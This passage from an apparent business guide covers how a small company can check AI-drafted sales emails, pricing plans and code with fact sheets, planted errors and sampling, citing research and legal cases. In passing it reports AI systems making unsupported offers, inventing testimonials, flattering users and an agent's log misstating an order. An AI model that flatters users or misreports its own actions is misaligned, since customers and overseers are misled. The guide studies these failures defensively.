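| The opening line, the length and the tone | Experience of selling to these buyers | The founder |
| Sending it to 300 strangers | The law where they live | A lawyer, once |

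The engineer can see immediately that the second sentence is false. If the engineer reviewed the draft alone, they would probably approve the rest, because an offer to freeze prices forever looks like ordinary sales talk.

### Checking every claim against a fact sheet

The company can make most of this review routine by keeping a fact sheet, one or two pages that list every claim, price and promise it is willing to make. The engineers keep the entries on the product correct, including what it doesn't do. The founder does the same for prices, discounts and guarantees. Each claim about results has the data behind it, each testimonial has the customer's exact words and written permission, and each comparison with a competitor has a source and a date. Anyone can then check a draft:

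1. Give the AI the sheet along with the request, and tell it to make no other factual claims.
2. Underline every fact, price, deadline and promise in the draft.
3. Find the entry that supports each one. Delete anything without an entry, or ask the person responsible for that subject to add one.
4. Check that the conditions are still there. If the sheet says "$2,000 a month plus tax", the email can't just say "$2,000 a month".
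5. Read the whole message as a customer would and write down what it seems to promise. A set of true sentences can still give a false impression.

As in Lijo's experiment, there is a correct version to compare with, so even an engineer who has never sold anything can find most of the factual errors in an advertisement. The reference sheet can't show whether the advertisement is any good, and an error on the sheet will spread to every message.

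How much review a message needs depends on what it commits the company to:

- **Quotes, discounts, guarantees and delivery dates.** These can bind the company, so the founder approves each one by name before it goes out. If the founder is away, one named engineer does it.
- **Testimonials, comparisons with competitors and claims of results.** The founder and an engineer check every one against the evidence itself, as well as the sheet.
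- **Routine messages.** The sender checks the draft against the sheet and sends it. Once a month, an engineer reads 20 sent messages chosen at random and records any errors.

In the company's review table, having a second person read an email to one customer costs, on average, $5 more than it saves. But if the AI puts the same wrong sentence into 100 emails, the loss rises from $100 to $10,000, and a $10 check of the shared text saves an average of $490 after its cost. The company should therefore review a template or an automated sequence fully before switching it on.

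A website chatbot needs an automatic check because nobody can read its answers before the customer does. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a trial on 100 live websites in which software checked every price, discount and policy statement against the site's own data before displaying it. Auditors still found unsupported claims in 0.15% of messages from Javo, an AI trained on sales conversations, and in 0.56% of those from the general-purpose model GPT-5.2, which also made three unauthorised offers. Every AI in the trial had this check, so the trial doesn't show how many errors the check stopped. Tannenbaum runs the company that makes Javo, and no independent statistician reviewed the results.

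Telling an AI to sell may itself cause some of these errors. In a tiny pilot with invented products, *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) found that an AI told to act as a sales representative proposed a next step more often than an ordinary assistant did, but chose the right product no more often. Some answers also contained unsupported offers.

### When the company has to pay for its chatbot's mistake

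The best-known case about an AI's promise to a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly said that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

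Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the company was responsible for everything on its website and had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

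The correct page didn't protect Air Canada from liability, because the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. The software company likewise can't rely on its price page to correct a wrong email. A dated fact sheet and a record of checks might help the company show that it took reasonable care, though the tribunal didn't consider any such system.

Business Law Today points out that this wasn't a court decision. Air Canada also never submitted the contract terms it relied on, so the case doesn't show whether a well-written term would have protected it. Many business contracts say that earlier promises don't count, and the founder can ask the lawyer whether the company's does. But a customer who bought the software for its weekend support will be unhappy whatever the contract says.

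### Testimonials and claims of results

An AI asked for a persuasive web page may include praise from a customer who doesn't exist. Publishing that praise in the United States could break a rule that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator, has enforced since 21 October 2024. According to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), the rule bans reviews and testimonials that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or what they experienced, including AI-generated ones. It also bans rewards that depend on a review being positive, and reviews by employees who don't clearly disclose their connection.

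The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). The maximum normally rises every year, but the government cancelled the 2026 increase because a funding lapse left it without the necessary inflation data, according to a notice from the FCC, the US communications regulator. If the FTC counted three invented testimonials as three violations, the company could owe up to $159,264.

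If an advertisement is deceptive but contains no fake review, the FTC normally can't get civil penalties unless the advertiser has broken a specific rule or an earlier order, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The FTC can still sue to stop the claim, and a competitor can sue over a false comparison. Under US law, a company should also have evidence for a factual claim before publishing it, so the engineer has to measure the time saved before sending the "40% less time" email. The engineer should also check the calculation, because the sales and marketing staff in Virk and Liu's surveys missed serious flaws in an AI's analysis of sales data.

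So far, most of the businesses the FTC has named stand accused of much more than a careless testimonial:

- DLA Piper (2025) describes a case against Growth Cave that combined false earnings claims with testimonials from people who hid that they worked for the company.
- The FTC accused the telehealth firm NextMed of misleading prices, fake reviews and deceptive weight-loss claims.
- In May 2026, the government sued Premium Home Service, which, according to the complaint reported by Inside Privacy, posed as a repair business but employed no technicians.

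The ten warning letters that the FTC sent in December 2025 concerned conduct closer to what a small, new company with no reviews might do innocently. According to KJK (2026), the letters mentioned paying employees to ask friends and family for five-star reviews, and getting reviews from people who had never used the product.

The FTC has also set aside its order banning Rytr, an AI writing service, from generating reviews. Mondaq reports that the agency concluded that its complaint had failed to meet the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. An AI tool may therefore offer to write a testimonial, but the rule still applies to the company that publishes it.

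### Rules on emailing strangers

An email can be accurate in every word and still break the law, because the rules on outreach mostly concern who receives it and how they can make it stop. They differ widely between countries:

| Where the recipient is | Main rule for marketing emails | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | No prior consent needed, but the sender and subject line must be honest, with a postal address and a way to opt out | $53,088 per email |
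| European Union | Consent for most emails to individuals, with an exception for existing customers. Rules for business addresses vary by country | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under data-protection law |
| United Kingdom | Consent for individuals and sole traders, with an exception for existing customers. Companies can receive emails without it | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
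| Canada | Consent, which the law sometimes presumes, for example from an existing business relationship | C$10 million per violation for a company |

The UK figure comes from a 2025 law that raised the limit from £500,000. Small companies rarely pay close to these maximums, but the penalties can grow with the size of the mailing.

In the EU and the UK, a named person's work email address also counts as personal data. If an AI agent collected the 300 addresses from websites, the company generally has to tell the recipients where it got their addresses, no later than in its first message. It must also stop marketing to anyone who objects. An email that looks fine to an American reader could break these rules for 40 of its recipients.

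The engineer can't learn all this for one campaign. The company can ask a lawyer to approve the countries, the source of the addresses, the footer and the opt-out process once, and then reuse those arrangements. The engineer can also test the opt-out without legal knowledge by adding their own address to the list, unsubscribing after the first email, and seeing whether the second one arrives. US law gives the company ten business days to process an opt-out.

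### Whether AI makes weak sellers better

Once the facts and the mailing list are in order, the engineer still has to persuade someone. There is some evidence that AI helps beginners most. Dang and Nguyen report that in a 2024 field experiment by Liao and colleagues, inexperienced e-commerce sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. The beginners presumably started further behind, so they may not have caught up.

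Liao also worked on an experiment that found the opposite. *From Mundane to Creative*, by Luo, Jia and colleagues, describes a company that sold credit cards by phone. For some customers, an AI made the first contact and passed those who showed interest to human agents, who tried to close the sale. The Fox School of Business's *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* reports that, across 40 agents and 3,144 calls, using the AI this way almost doubled sales and let agents answer 2.33 times as many questions that their scripts didn't cover. But the most skilled agents benefited most. The weaker ones no longer had easy calls and struggled with interested customers who asked hard questions.

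*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) suggests that AI narrows the gap between workers when it helps them during the task, and widens the gap when it does the easy part and leaves them the hard part. It contrasts the credit-card experiment with a customer-support assistant that suggested replies during conversations. The assistant raised productivity by 15% on average and by up to 30% among less experienced staff. In an earlier study of AI coaching, the middle-ranked agents gained most (described in *The impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) coaches on sales agents*, Fox School of Business).

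The engineer's email campaign combines both situations. The AI helps with the writing, but if the email works, the engineer will be talking to interested buyers who want a discount or ask why they should switch. The company should decide who will answer them before it sends the email, and that person should probably be the founder.

Newer field results concern whole companies more than individual sellers:

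- **Answering customers' questions.** Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven experiments that a large online retailer ran in 2023 and 2024. A chatbot for questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3%, compared with offering no such help. AI-written advertising had no detectable effect on sales.
- **Making advertisements.** Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, assigned 2,234 people to work with a person or an AI. The teams with an AI made 50% more advertisements per worker and wrote better text, but the all-human teams made better images.
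- **Replacing chat staff.** In Tannenbaum's website trial, 11.26% of the visitors who chatted with Javo went on to buy, book or become a qualified lead, against 11.20% of those who chatted with human staff. A conversation cost 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with a person.

The retailer's AI is now old, and current systems surely write better advertisements. Still, a chatbot is more likely to increase sales if customers previously had nobody to ask, as is often true at a five-person company.

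Some experienced sellers would tell the engineer not to try. The sales blog Partners in Excellence quotes James Pursey's advice at a seminar: "If you can't do it yourself, you probably shouldn't be using AI!" The blogger would go further and require people to be able to do it excellently. The blogger argues that people who know little about sales think every draft looks good. The best sellers, according to the blog, question the AI at length before asking for a draft. They ask for five approaches and the three biggest flaws in each, then rewrite the result using what they know about the customer.

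This is Lightcone's rule applied to sales, and it has the same weakness. If beginners can gain more from AI than experts, forbidding beginners to use it wastes some of the benefit. As with the marketing specialists at IG, knowing what good work looks like may be enough. The advice makes more sense as a rule for the company. Before it sends 300 sales emails, it should have someone who can recognise a good one. The engineer can draft three versions if the founder spends ten minutes choosing between them.

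### Why reply rates teach a small team so little

The engineer might prefer to let customers decide which version is best. Efti, who runs the sales-software company Close, argues that only response rates matter when judging emails to strangers. But his company built its tools on its experience sending tens of thousands of emails, and the engineer is sending 300.

Suppose one email gets replies from 2% of recipients and another from 3%. That is a valuable difference, since the second brings in half as many replies again. The usual formula for the number of emails needed to detect it is:

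emails per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two reply rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With 2% and 3%, the answer is 7.84 × 0.0487 ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800 emails in each group. Larger differences need far fewer:

| Reply rates | Emails in each group | Time needed at 50 emails a week |
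| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 | Nearly three years |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 10 months |
| 2% and 6% | 370 | 15 weeks |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 8 weeks |

If the engineer runs a smaller test, sending 200 of each email, the expected result is four replies against six, but the worse email will get more replies about one time in five.

Errors can also raise reply rates. The false promise of weekend support might well attract more replies than an honest email, and an underpriced offer would look very successful. A company that keeps whichever version gets the most replies may gradually end up with more exaggerated emails.

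A small team can learn more from the same 300 emails in other ways:

- **Look for failure instead of small improvements.** If an email would normally get replies from 2% of recipients, there is only about a 5% chance that 150 emails in a row will get none. After 150 without a reply, the engineer should stop and change something.
- **Test big differences.** A different kind of customer or a different offer might triple the reply rate. A new subject line probably won't.
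- **Read the replies.** One person who asks about weekend support reveals an error that the reply rate would hide. Several who ask what the product does show that the email is unclear.
- **Ask a few likely buyers first.** The engineer can show the draft to five people who do the customer's job, take it away, and ask what the company sells, what it costs and what it promises. Any answer that differs from the fact sheet shows what to rewrite before the other 295 people see it.

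## Reviewing AI-drafted strategy

An engineer can show a sales email to five likely buyers and learn the same day whether they understood it, but a founder can't check an AI-drafted pricing plan that way. If the company changes its prices in January, its sales in June will depend on the new prices, what competitors did, and whether one large customer cut its budget, and nobody will be able to see what the old prices would have earned.

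*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, 2026) describes strategy as choosing present actions that create superior future value. For a small company, that means deciding what to charge, whom to sell to and what to build next. Unlike with tax rates, the founder has no document to check such a plan against, and luck can hide the plan's quality even after the results arrive. Suppose a good plan succeeds 60% of the time and a poor one 40%. If one company tries the good plan and another tries the poor one, the good plan does better in 36% of cases and the poor one in 16%. In the other 48%, both succeed or both fail.

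### How well experts can judge a plan

The company's review table lists a pricing consultant as catching 40% of the errors in the plan. That figure is a guess, and the evidence suggests it could be far off for any particular consultant. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which 47 people with European business experience wrote 413 problems from cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Two experts graded every AI answer, and their rankings agreed only weakly. Given any two answers to the same problem, they preferred the same one about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

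In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) collected expert scores for 300 product ideas on qualities such as market size and competitive advantage. The experts disagreed substantially on exact scores but less on the simpler question of which ideas to select. A founder who pays a consultant should therefore ask "Would you do this, and what would change your mind?" instead of asking for a score out of ten.

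Arnal and colleagues also found that experts did much better than AI. The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the problems, while answers written by experts solved 92.4% of a sample of 33. The comparison favors the experts, because each had written both the problem they answered and its checklist. Each problem had also been reworked until a small AI model failed at least 40% of its checklist. Still, the graders, who didn't know which answers came from people, put the expert's answer first in 74% of their rankings. They gave the models their lowest marks for reasoning, which is harder for an outsider to judge than clear writing. The test was run by the company Sovrano AI. Newer models would presumably do better.

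### What happened when small businesses took AI advice

These graders judged advice on paper, whereas Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, measured what happened to businesses that received it. They recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs through Facebook advertisements. The typical participant was 26, had a college degree and had run a business for a year. The businesses included poultry farms, food stalls and shops selling computer access, and most made a monthly profit of between $15 and $340.

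The researchers randomly gave 322 of the entrepreneurs free use of a WhatsApp adviser that ran on GPT-4. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, explaining the benefits of each and how to carry it out. One coffee vendor asked how to politely refuse credit to customers who don't pay. The other 318 entrepreneurs received a standard business guide, so that both groups got something meant to help. The researchers surveyed everyone's revenue and profit three times before the adviser became available and four times over roughly the next two months.

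On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. The researchers had planned in advance to look separately at businesses that started below and above the median:

| Businesses | Effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | None detected |
| Weaker at the start | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | Nearly 10% lower |
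| Stronger at the start | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | About 15% higher |

The gain among the stronger businesses is uncertain because its interval includes zero, and it was not statistically significant after Otis and colleagues later corrected for the number of effects they had tested. The loss among the weaker businesses and the difference between the groups are more certain, since both remained significant after that correction.

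*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science*, suggests that the gap between stronger and weaker entrepreneurs came from which advice they chose to act on. Neither their questions nor the AI's answers appeared to account for it, and the published version rejects the researchers' earlier explanation that the weaker entrepreneurs had asked about harder problems. An example in the appendix contrasts cutting prices, which any business can do and which may lose it money, with renting out new gaming accessories, which suits one particular shop. If the AI suggests both kinds of action, the result depends on the entrepreneur's judgment.

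This is the closest available evidence to the founder's situation, and it supports the idea that the operator's judgment limits how useful AI advice is. Familiarity with AI apparently did not substitute for that judgment, as the researchers found no evidence that regular ChatGPT users fared differently from the rest. But the weaker entrepreneurs were not necessarily worse judges. They may have had less money, and cutting prices requires none. The entrepreneurs also reported their own revenue and profit, and two months is a short time for a strategy to work. The model, GPT-4, is old, released by OpenAI in March 2023. Current systems surely make fewer bad suggestions, though someone still has to choose which suggestions to follow.

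### Fashionable advice and flattery

Some bad advice is hard to recognise because it sounds modern. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports on a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona that put business dilemmas to seven AI models in 15,000 simulations. Each dilemma offered two options, such as using technology to replace workers' tasks or to support the workers. The researchers expected the models' choices to vary if they were responding to the details of each case. Instead, the models usually clustered around the same option, and in many cases they still chose it when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons. The researchers named this pattern *trendslop*.

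Giving the same answer every time isn't always a mistake, because one option may be better for most companies. But the study shows that the models respond little to circumstances, and a company gains little from a plan that its competitors also received. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026), a review of 112 studies, cites an analysis of 291,314 launches on Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products. The share of distinctive launches fell from 25% to 16% after ChatGPT's release. Other things changed in those years too, but the fall was steepest in categories where AI could most easily help with ideas.

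The founder can test for generic advice in a few minutes by opening a new conversation, describing a company in the opposite circumstances, and asking the same question. If the AI recommends charging by use both to a company whose customers want predictable bills and to one whose customers don't care, the recommendation isn't based on what the customers want.

An AI may also praise whatever plan the founder brings to it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, involving 1,604 people in total, on quarrels with other people. Flattering answers made participants more convinced that they were right and more trusting of the AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. The AI's wording was flattering, but people who consulted it still made more accurate choices on average when a question had a correct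 answer. Their choices also became more alike. A version designed to be more flattering weakened that effect but did not reverse it.

Neither experiment tested business plans. The second one's researchers say that flattery could do more harm on subjects tied to a person's identity, and a founder's plan may be one. People in that experiment also became more confident. That is fine when their accuracy also improves, but a founder judging a pricing plan can't tell whether theirs has. As a simple precaution, the founder can describe two plans to the AI in equally neutral words without revealing which is their own.

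### When to trust an AI's forecast

AI does better when it has to predict a definite result. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared AI and human predictions about 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter in late 2025. The researchers gave 19 AI models anonymous summaries of the projects and asked which of each pair would raise more. They asked 346 managers the same question, and three people with business-school training and experience in fields such as investment banking ranked all 30 projects.

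| Forecaster | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- |
| Best AI model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 79% |
| Best of the three trained investors | 67% |
| The managers' combined ranking | 56% |
| Worst of the three trained investors | 52% |

With only 30 projects, the gap between the best model and the best investor could be chance. The gap between the three investors matters more to a founder who wants to hire one, because nobody could have known beforehand which of them to believe. Some AI models did poorly too, including two of Anthropic's. Asking one model once is probably a mistake. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) had AI models rank business models. The individual evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but when they were combined, the rankings tended to resemble experts' rankings.

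The forecasting website Metaculus provides a larger test by regularly pitting professional forecasters against AI systems on questions about events in the coming months. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. The four best individual forecasters were still human, and a team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than the team of the best ten.

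The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, on another set of questions, AI probably predicts as well as superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees in *Not So Fast*. It says that AI has not equalled its forecasters in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small. It also objects that tournament questions are all short-term, which is a fair point about five-year strategies but less so about a price that a company can try for two months.

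The founder should therefore probably give more weight to an AI's forecasts than to its choice of plan. Developers can check forecasts against what happens by their deadlines and find out which systems are good at forecasting. They can't test recommendations this way, and the right recommendation also depends on how much risk the founder wants to take. Csaszar similarly thinks that AI can do strategy if people make strategy verifiable, but not by having a chief executive ask a model for the company's next move. Even so, the founder can't expect tournament accuracy, because a tournament question about a public event is easier for an AI to research than one about 20 of the company's possible customers.

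### A procedure for reviewing a plan

The following steps turn as much of a plan as possible into things that somebody can check:

1. Before reading the AI's draft, write down what you would do and what you expect to happen.
2. Split the draft into facts, assumptions, forecasts and choices.
3. Check the facts at their source.
4. Ask what would have to be true for the plan to beat what you do now.
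5. Compare it with similar past cases, including failures.
6. Obtain the strongest case against it.
7. Run a small test that you can reverse.
8. Before the test starts, write down the result that will end it.

The first step matters because people struggle to recall their own doubts after reading a confidently written draft. It also gives the founder something to compare the draft with. Not every plan needs all eight steps. Based on the review table's figures for the pricing plan, four hours of the founder's time are worth spending only if they raise the detection rate by at least 20 percentage points.

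#### The pricing plan, step by step

Suppose the company charges each of its 50 customers a flat $2,000 a month and wins 20% of the proposals it sends. The founder writes down that they would keep the price and expect to go on winning 20%. Then they open the AI's draft, which recommends charging $1,000 a month plus $1 for every invoice the customer sends through the software. (All the figures are invented.) Its main sentences need different treatment:

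| Sentence in the draft | Kind | What the company does with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Your customers send an average of 1,200 invoices a month." | Fact | An engineer checks the software's records |
| "New customers will send about as many." | Assumption | The founder asks the next few prospects |
| "A lower starting price will raise the share of proposals you win from 20% to 30%." | Forecast | The founder asks for a probability and a date |
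| "Charge by use, so that you grow with your customers." | Choice | The founder decides |

The engineer, who knows nothing about pricing, found that the average is correct but misleading. In the records, 45 customers send about 700 invoices each, and five send about 5,700 each. Under the new price, the 45 would each pay $1,700, which is $300 less than now, while the other five would each pay $6,700, more than triple their current bills. The draft's projection of $2,200 per customer holds only if those five stay.

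Next, the founder asks what would have to be true for the plan to earn as much as the current price. The company wins 20% of its proposals and a typical new customer pays $2,000 a month, so each proposal brings in an average of $400 a month. If a typical new customer pays $1,700 instead, the company has to win at least 400 ÷ 1,700 = 23.5% of proposals to match that. By the formula for comparing reply rates, it would need more than 2,000 proposals at each price to detect a rise from 20% to 23.5%, and it sends ten a month. The plan therefore relies on an improvement too small for the company to confirm. The founder raises the fixed part of the price to $1,300, so that a typical new customer still pays $2,000. The plan now earns as much as before if the company keeps winning at least 20% of its proposals.

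To find past cases, the founder asks an AI to name software companies that switched from flat prices to charging by use, including any that switched back, and reads each company's announcement. The list will probably contain too many successes, because companies publicise those. The founder's own company also offers a past case. After its last price rise, it won fewer proposals for a month, until the founder learned to explain the new price, and a bad January might have the same cause this time.

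To get the case against the plan, the founder opens a new conversation and writes, "A company tried this price for a year and gave it up. What went wrong?" Asking the AI to explain an imagined failure leaves it less room to praise the plan. One reason it gives is that customers may combine several invoices into one to reduce their bills. An engineer confirms that the software allows this, so the company will watch for it. If the founder still couldn't choose between the two prices, they could have two AIs each argue for one.

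The company will offer the new price in its next 20 proposals, during January and February 2027. Existing customers will keep the flat price, and new ones can switch to the flat price after three months. The lawyer will approve the new payment clause once. The founder will write down that the company will drop the plan if two or fewer of the 20 sign. Without that rule, someone who likes the plan could easily call two signatures a promising start.

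The rule isn't very precise. If the company would really win 30% of proposals at the new price, it has only a 4% chance of abandoning the plan by mistake. But if the share has fallen to 10%, the rule fails to end the plan 32% of the time. It also won't detect a small improvement.

#### Scoring the forecasts

Before the test, the founder and the AI each give probabilities for two events. If the company won 30% of proposals, as the draft assumes, it would have a 76% chance of getting at least five signatures from 20. Asked in a new conversation, the AI puts the chance at 60%, lower than its own plan implies.

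The *Brier score* measures how far a probability was from what happened:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose that five customers sign, and one of them asks for the flat price:

| Event by 28 February | Founder | AI | Happened? | Founder's score | AI's score |
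| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least five of the 20 sign | 40% | 60% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| At least one new customer asks for the flat price | 60% | 20% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Average | | | | 0.26 | 0.40 |

The AI's sales forecast was closer, but its confident forecast that nobody would mind the variable bills hurt its score by more than the sales forecast helped. The founder scored better overall, but still slightly worse than someone who had said 50% both times. Two forecasts are too few to show whether to believe the founder or the AI next time. The scores become informative only after a few dozen forecasts, which the company can collect by attaching one or two to every plan.

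Five signatures out of 20 also don't prove that the new price sells better than the old one. If the company still won 20% of proposals, it would get at least five signatures 37% of the time. But the test didn't produce the result that would have ended the plan, and a typical customer pays the same either way. The founder can reasonably keep offering the new price to new customers and leave the five largest customers on the flat price.

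## How to find out whether the review is working

The founder can score the AI's sales forecasts because each one turns out right or wrong by a set date, but can't score reviews this way. An engineer's approval of a code change shows only that the engineer clicked a button and may have looked at the change. The company learns what the engineer missed only if the error later causes trouble and someone traces the trouble back to it.

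Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found that people can be confident in AI-written code without having fixed its errors. They had 36 people who knew some Python build small features with an AI coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a planted error that passed the automatic tests, and participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 errors. For 79% of the errors they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

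In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the tests, and most could honestly have written "Tested, works" on their reviews. But much of their checking could not have exposed the error. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. In five cases, people produced evidence of an error and misread it.

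The share of errors fixed rose with skill, from 17% among self-rated beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones. These figures are rough, because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but they are more direct evidence than Ma and colleagues had that people catch fewer errors in fields they know less about. The beginners were not correspondingly less confident.

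A clearer display of the AI's work may not help reviewers much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display on 12 people. The participants found errors faster but were hardly more accurate, and they felt surer of the agent's answer when they missed an error. In an earlier session, a participant read in an agent's log that it had put three items in an online food order, and believed it, but the cart contained two.

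Before measuring any of this, the company should check that rejecting something stops it. Jarmak built a queue to stop an AI agent from taking certain actions without a person's approval, and an audit later found ways around it. Some scripts carried on when a component was missing. An engineer can test the company's email system in five minutes by addressing a message to themselves, rejecting it, and seeing whether it arrives.

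### Planting errors

A document with planted errors comes with an answer key, so the team can count what a reviewer finds:

1. Someone who knows the field copies a real document and puts in three to five mistakes that would cost money. At least one should be an omission.
2. They write down the mistakes and set aside some unaltered documents, which will show how many false alarms the reviewer raises.
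3. The reviewer checks all of these in the usual way and the usual time, without knowing which documents are tests.
4. Someone counts the errors found, the errors missed and the false alarms.
5. The reviewer sees the answers, and the team deletes the altered copies.

The team should know that its reviews will be tested, but not when. To test code review, an engineer can resubmit an old change with new mistakes added, using a part of the system that can't reach customers.

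The founder can put a wrong price into a contract but can't write a convincing bad indemnity clause. A lawyer could write one in an hour, for about $300. The company's own files are a cheaper source of test errors. If the founder keeps each AI draft along with the lawyer's corrections, they can give the draft to a new AI reviewer and count how many of the errors the lawyer corrected appear on its list. This won't reveal errors the lawyer also missed.

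A small test measures the detection rate only roughly. If an engineer finds seven of ten planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 35% to 93%. Whether that is precise enough depends on the decision. By the formula for the value of a review, reading an ordinary code change is worthwhile only if the engineer catches more than half of the errors, so this result is too imprecise to show whether the review is worthwhile. Finding 28 of 40 would be enough, because the interval narrows to between 53% and 83%. For code that handles payments, reading is worthwhile above a detection rate of 1%, so finding seven of ten is more than enough.

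The result also depends on which errors the tester chooses. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 8% of the planted errors in one task and 75% in another, a difference that the researchers' pilot had not revealed. Reviewers of teaching videos caught large planted errors more often than small ones. The company should keep the mix of errors similar from test to test and base it on mistakes its AI has made.

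### Comparing two reviewers

Planted errors measure a reviewer. They don't show how many real errors are left in tomorrow's contract, which two people can estimate by reading it separately. Suppose one finds eight errors, the other finds six, and four are on both lists. The second reader found four of the first reader's eight, so they seem to find about half of what is there. If their six errors are half of the total, the total is 12:

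estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) ÷ errors found by both = 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12

Together they found 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 different errors, which leaves about two unfound. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate is too low when both readers find only the easy errors. Suppose the contract really contains 20 errors, of which 12 are wrong names and dates and eight are legal mistakes. If neither reader knows any law, they could produce the lists above and conclude that two errors remain when there are ten. The formula assumes that the second reader is as likely to find an error the first reader missed as one the first reader found. In practice, a mistake that is obvious to one person is usually obvious to the next, so the lists overlap too much. Two engineers reading a contract will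 have this problem, and so will two similar AI systems.

The estimate can also be too high if the founder looks for factual mistakes and the lawyer for legal ones, because their lists may hardly overlap. With no overlap, the formula gives no estimate. The estimate also changes a lot when the numbers are small. In the example, it rises from two unfound errors to five if there are three shared errors instead of four, and falls to less than one if there are five. A small overlap between two people looking for the same things is therefore a good reason for another reading, though a large overlap is only mildly reassuring.

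### Checking a random sample

There are too many sales emails and support replies for this. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They would have learned more about the quality of the grading by reading a few carefully.

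By Lijo's rule of thumb, if 30 randomly chosen emails contain no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 10%. At that rate, a random sample of 30 would contain no errors only 4% of the time. If one of the 30 contains an error, the rate could be as high as 15%.

All this assumes that the checker would have noticed an error. If the checker catches 70% of errors, 30 emails that look clean are consistent with an error rate of up to nearly 14%. The founder catches about one contract error in ten, so 30 contracts that look clean to the founder are consistent with a rate of up to 95%. A sample of unfamiliar work therefore has to go to someone who knows the field.

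The emails must also be chosen at random. If the engineer checks only those that somebody was worried about, the company learns how often its worries are justified, but not what it overlooks. For this reason, Jarmak recommends sampling work that nobody has flagged. The company already has an engineer read 20 sent messages each month. If a month's sample contains no errors, the true error rate could plausibly still be as high as about 14%. After three such months, that limit falls to 5%, provided the AI and its instructions stayed the same.

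### Keeping a log

A log needs one line per review, which takes about a minute to write. These entries are invented:

| Date | AI output | Model | Reviewer and time | What changed | What went wrong later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 January | Customer contract | A | Lawyer, 2 hours | Limited the indemnity, added a clause on data | Nothing by April |
| 12 January | Email to 40 customers | A | Engineer, 4 minutes | Nothing | Two customers asked for the weekend support it promised |
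| 13 January | Invoice code | A | Engineer, 25 minutes | Corrected the rounding | Nothing by April |
| 14 January | Reply to a supplier | B | Founder, 5 minutes | Rejected it and wrote a new one | Not sent |

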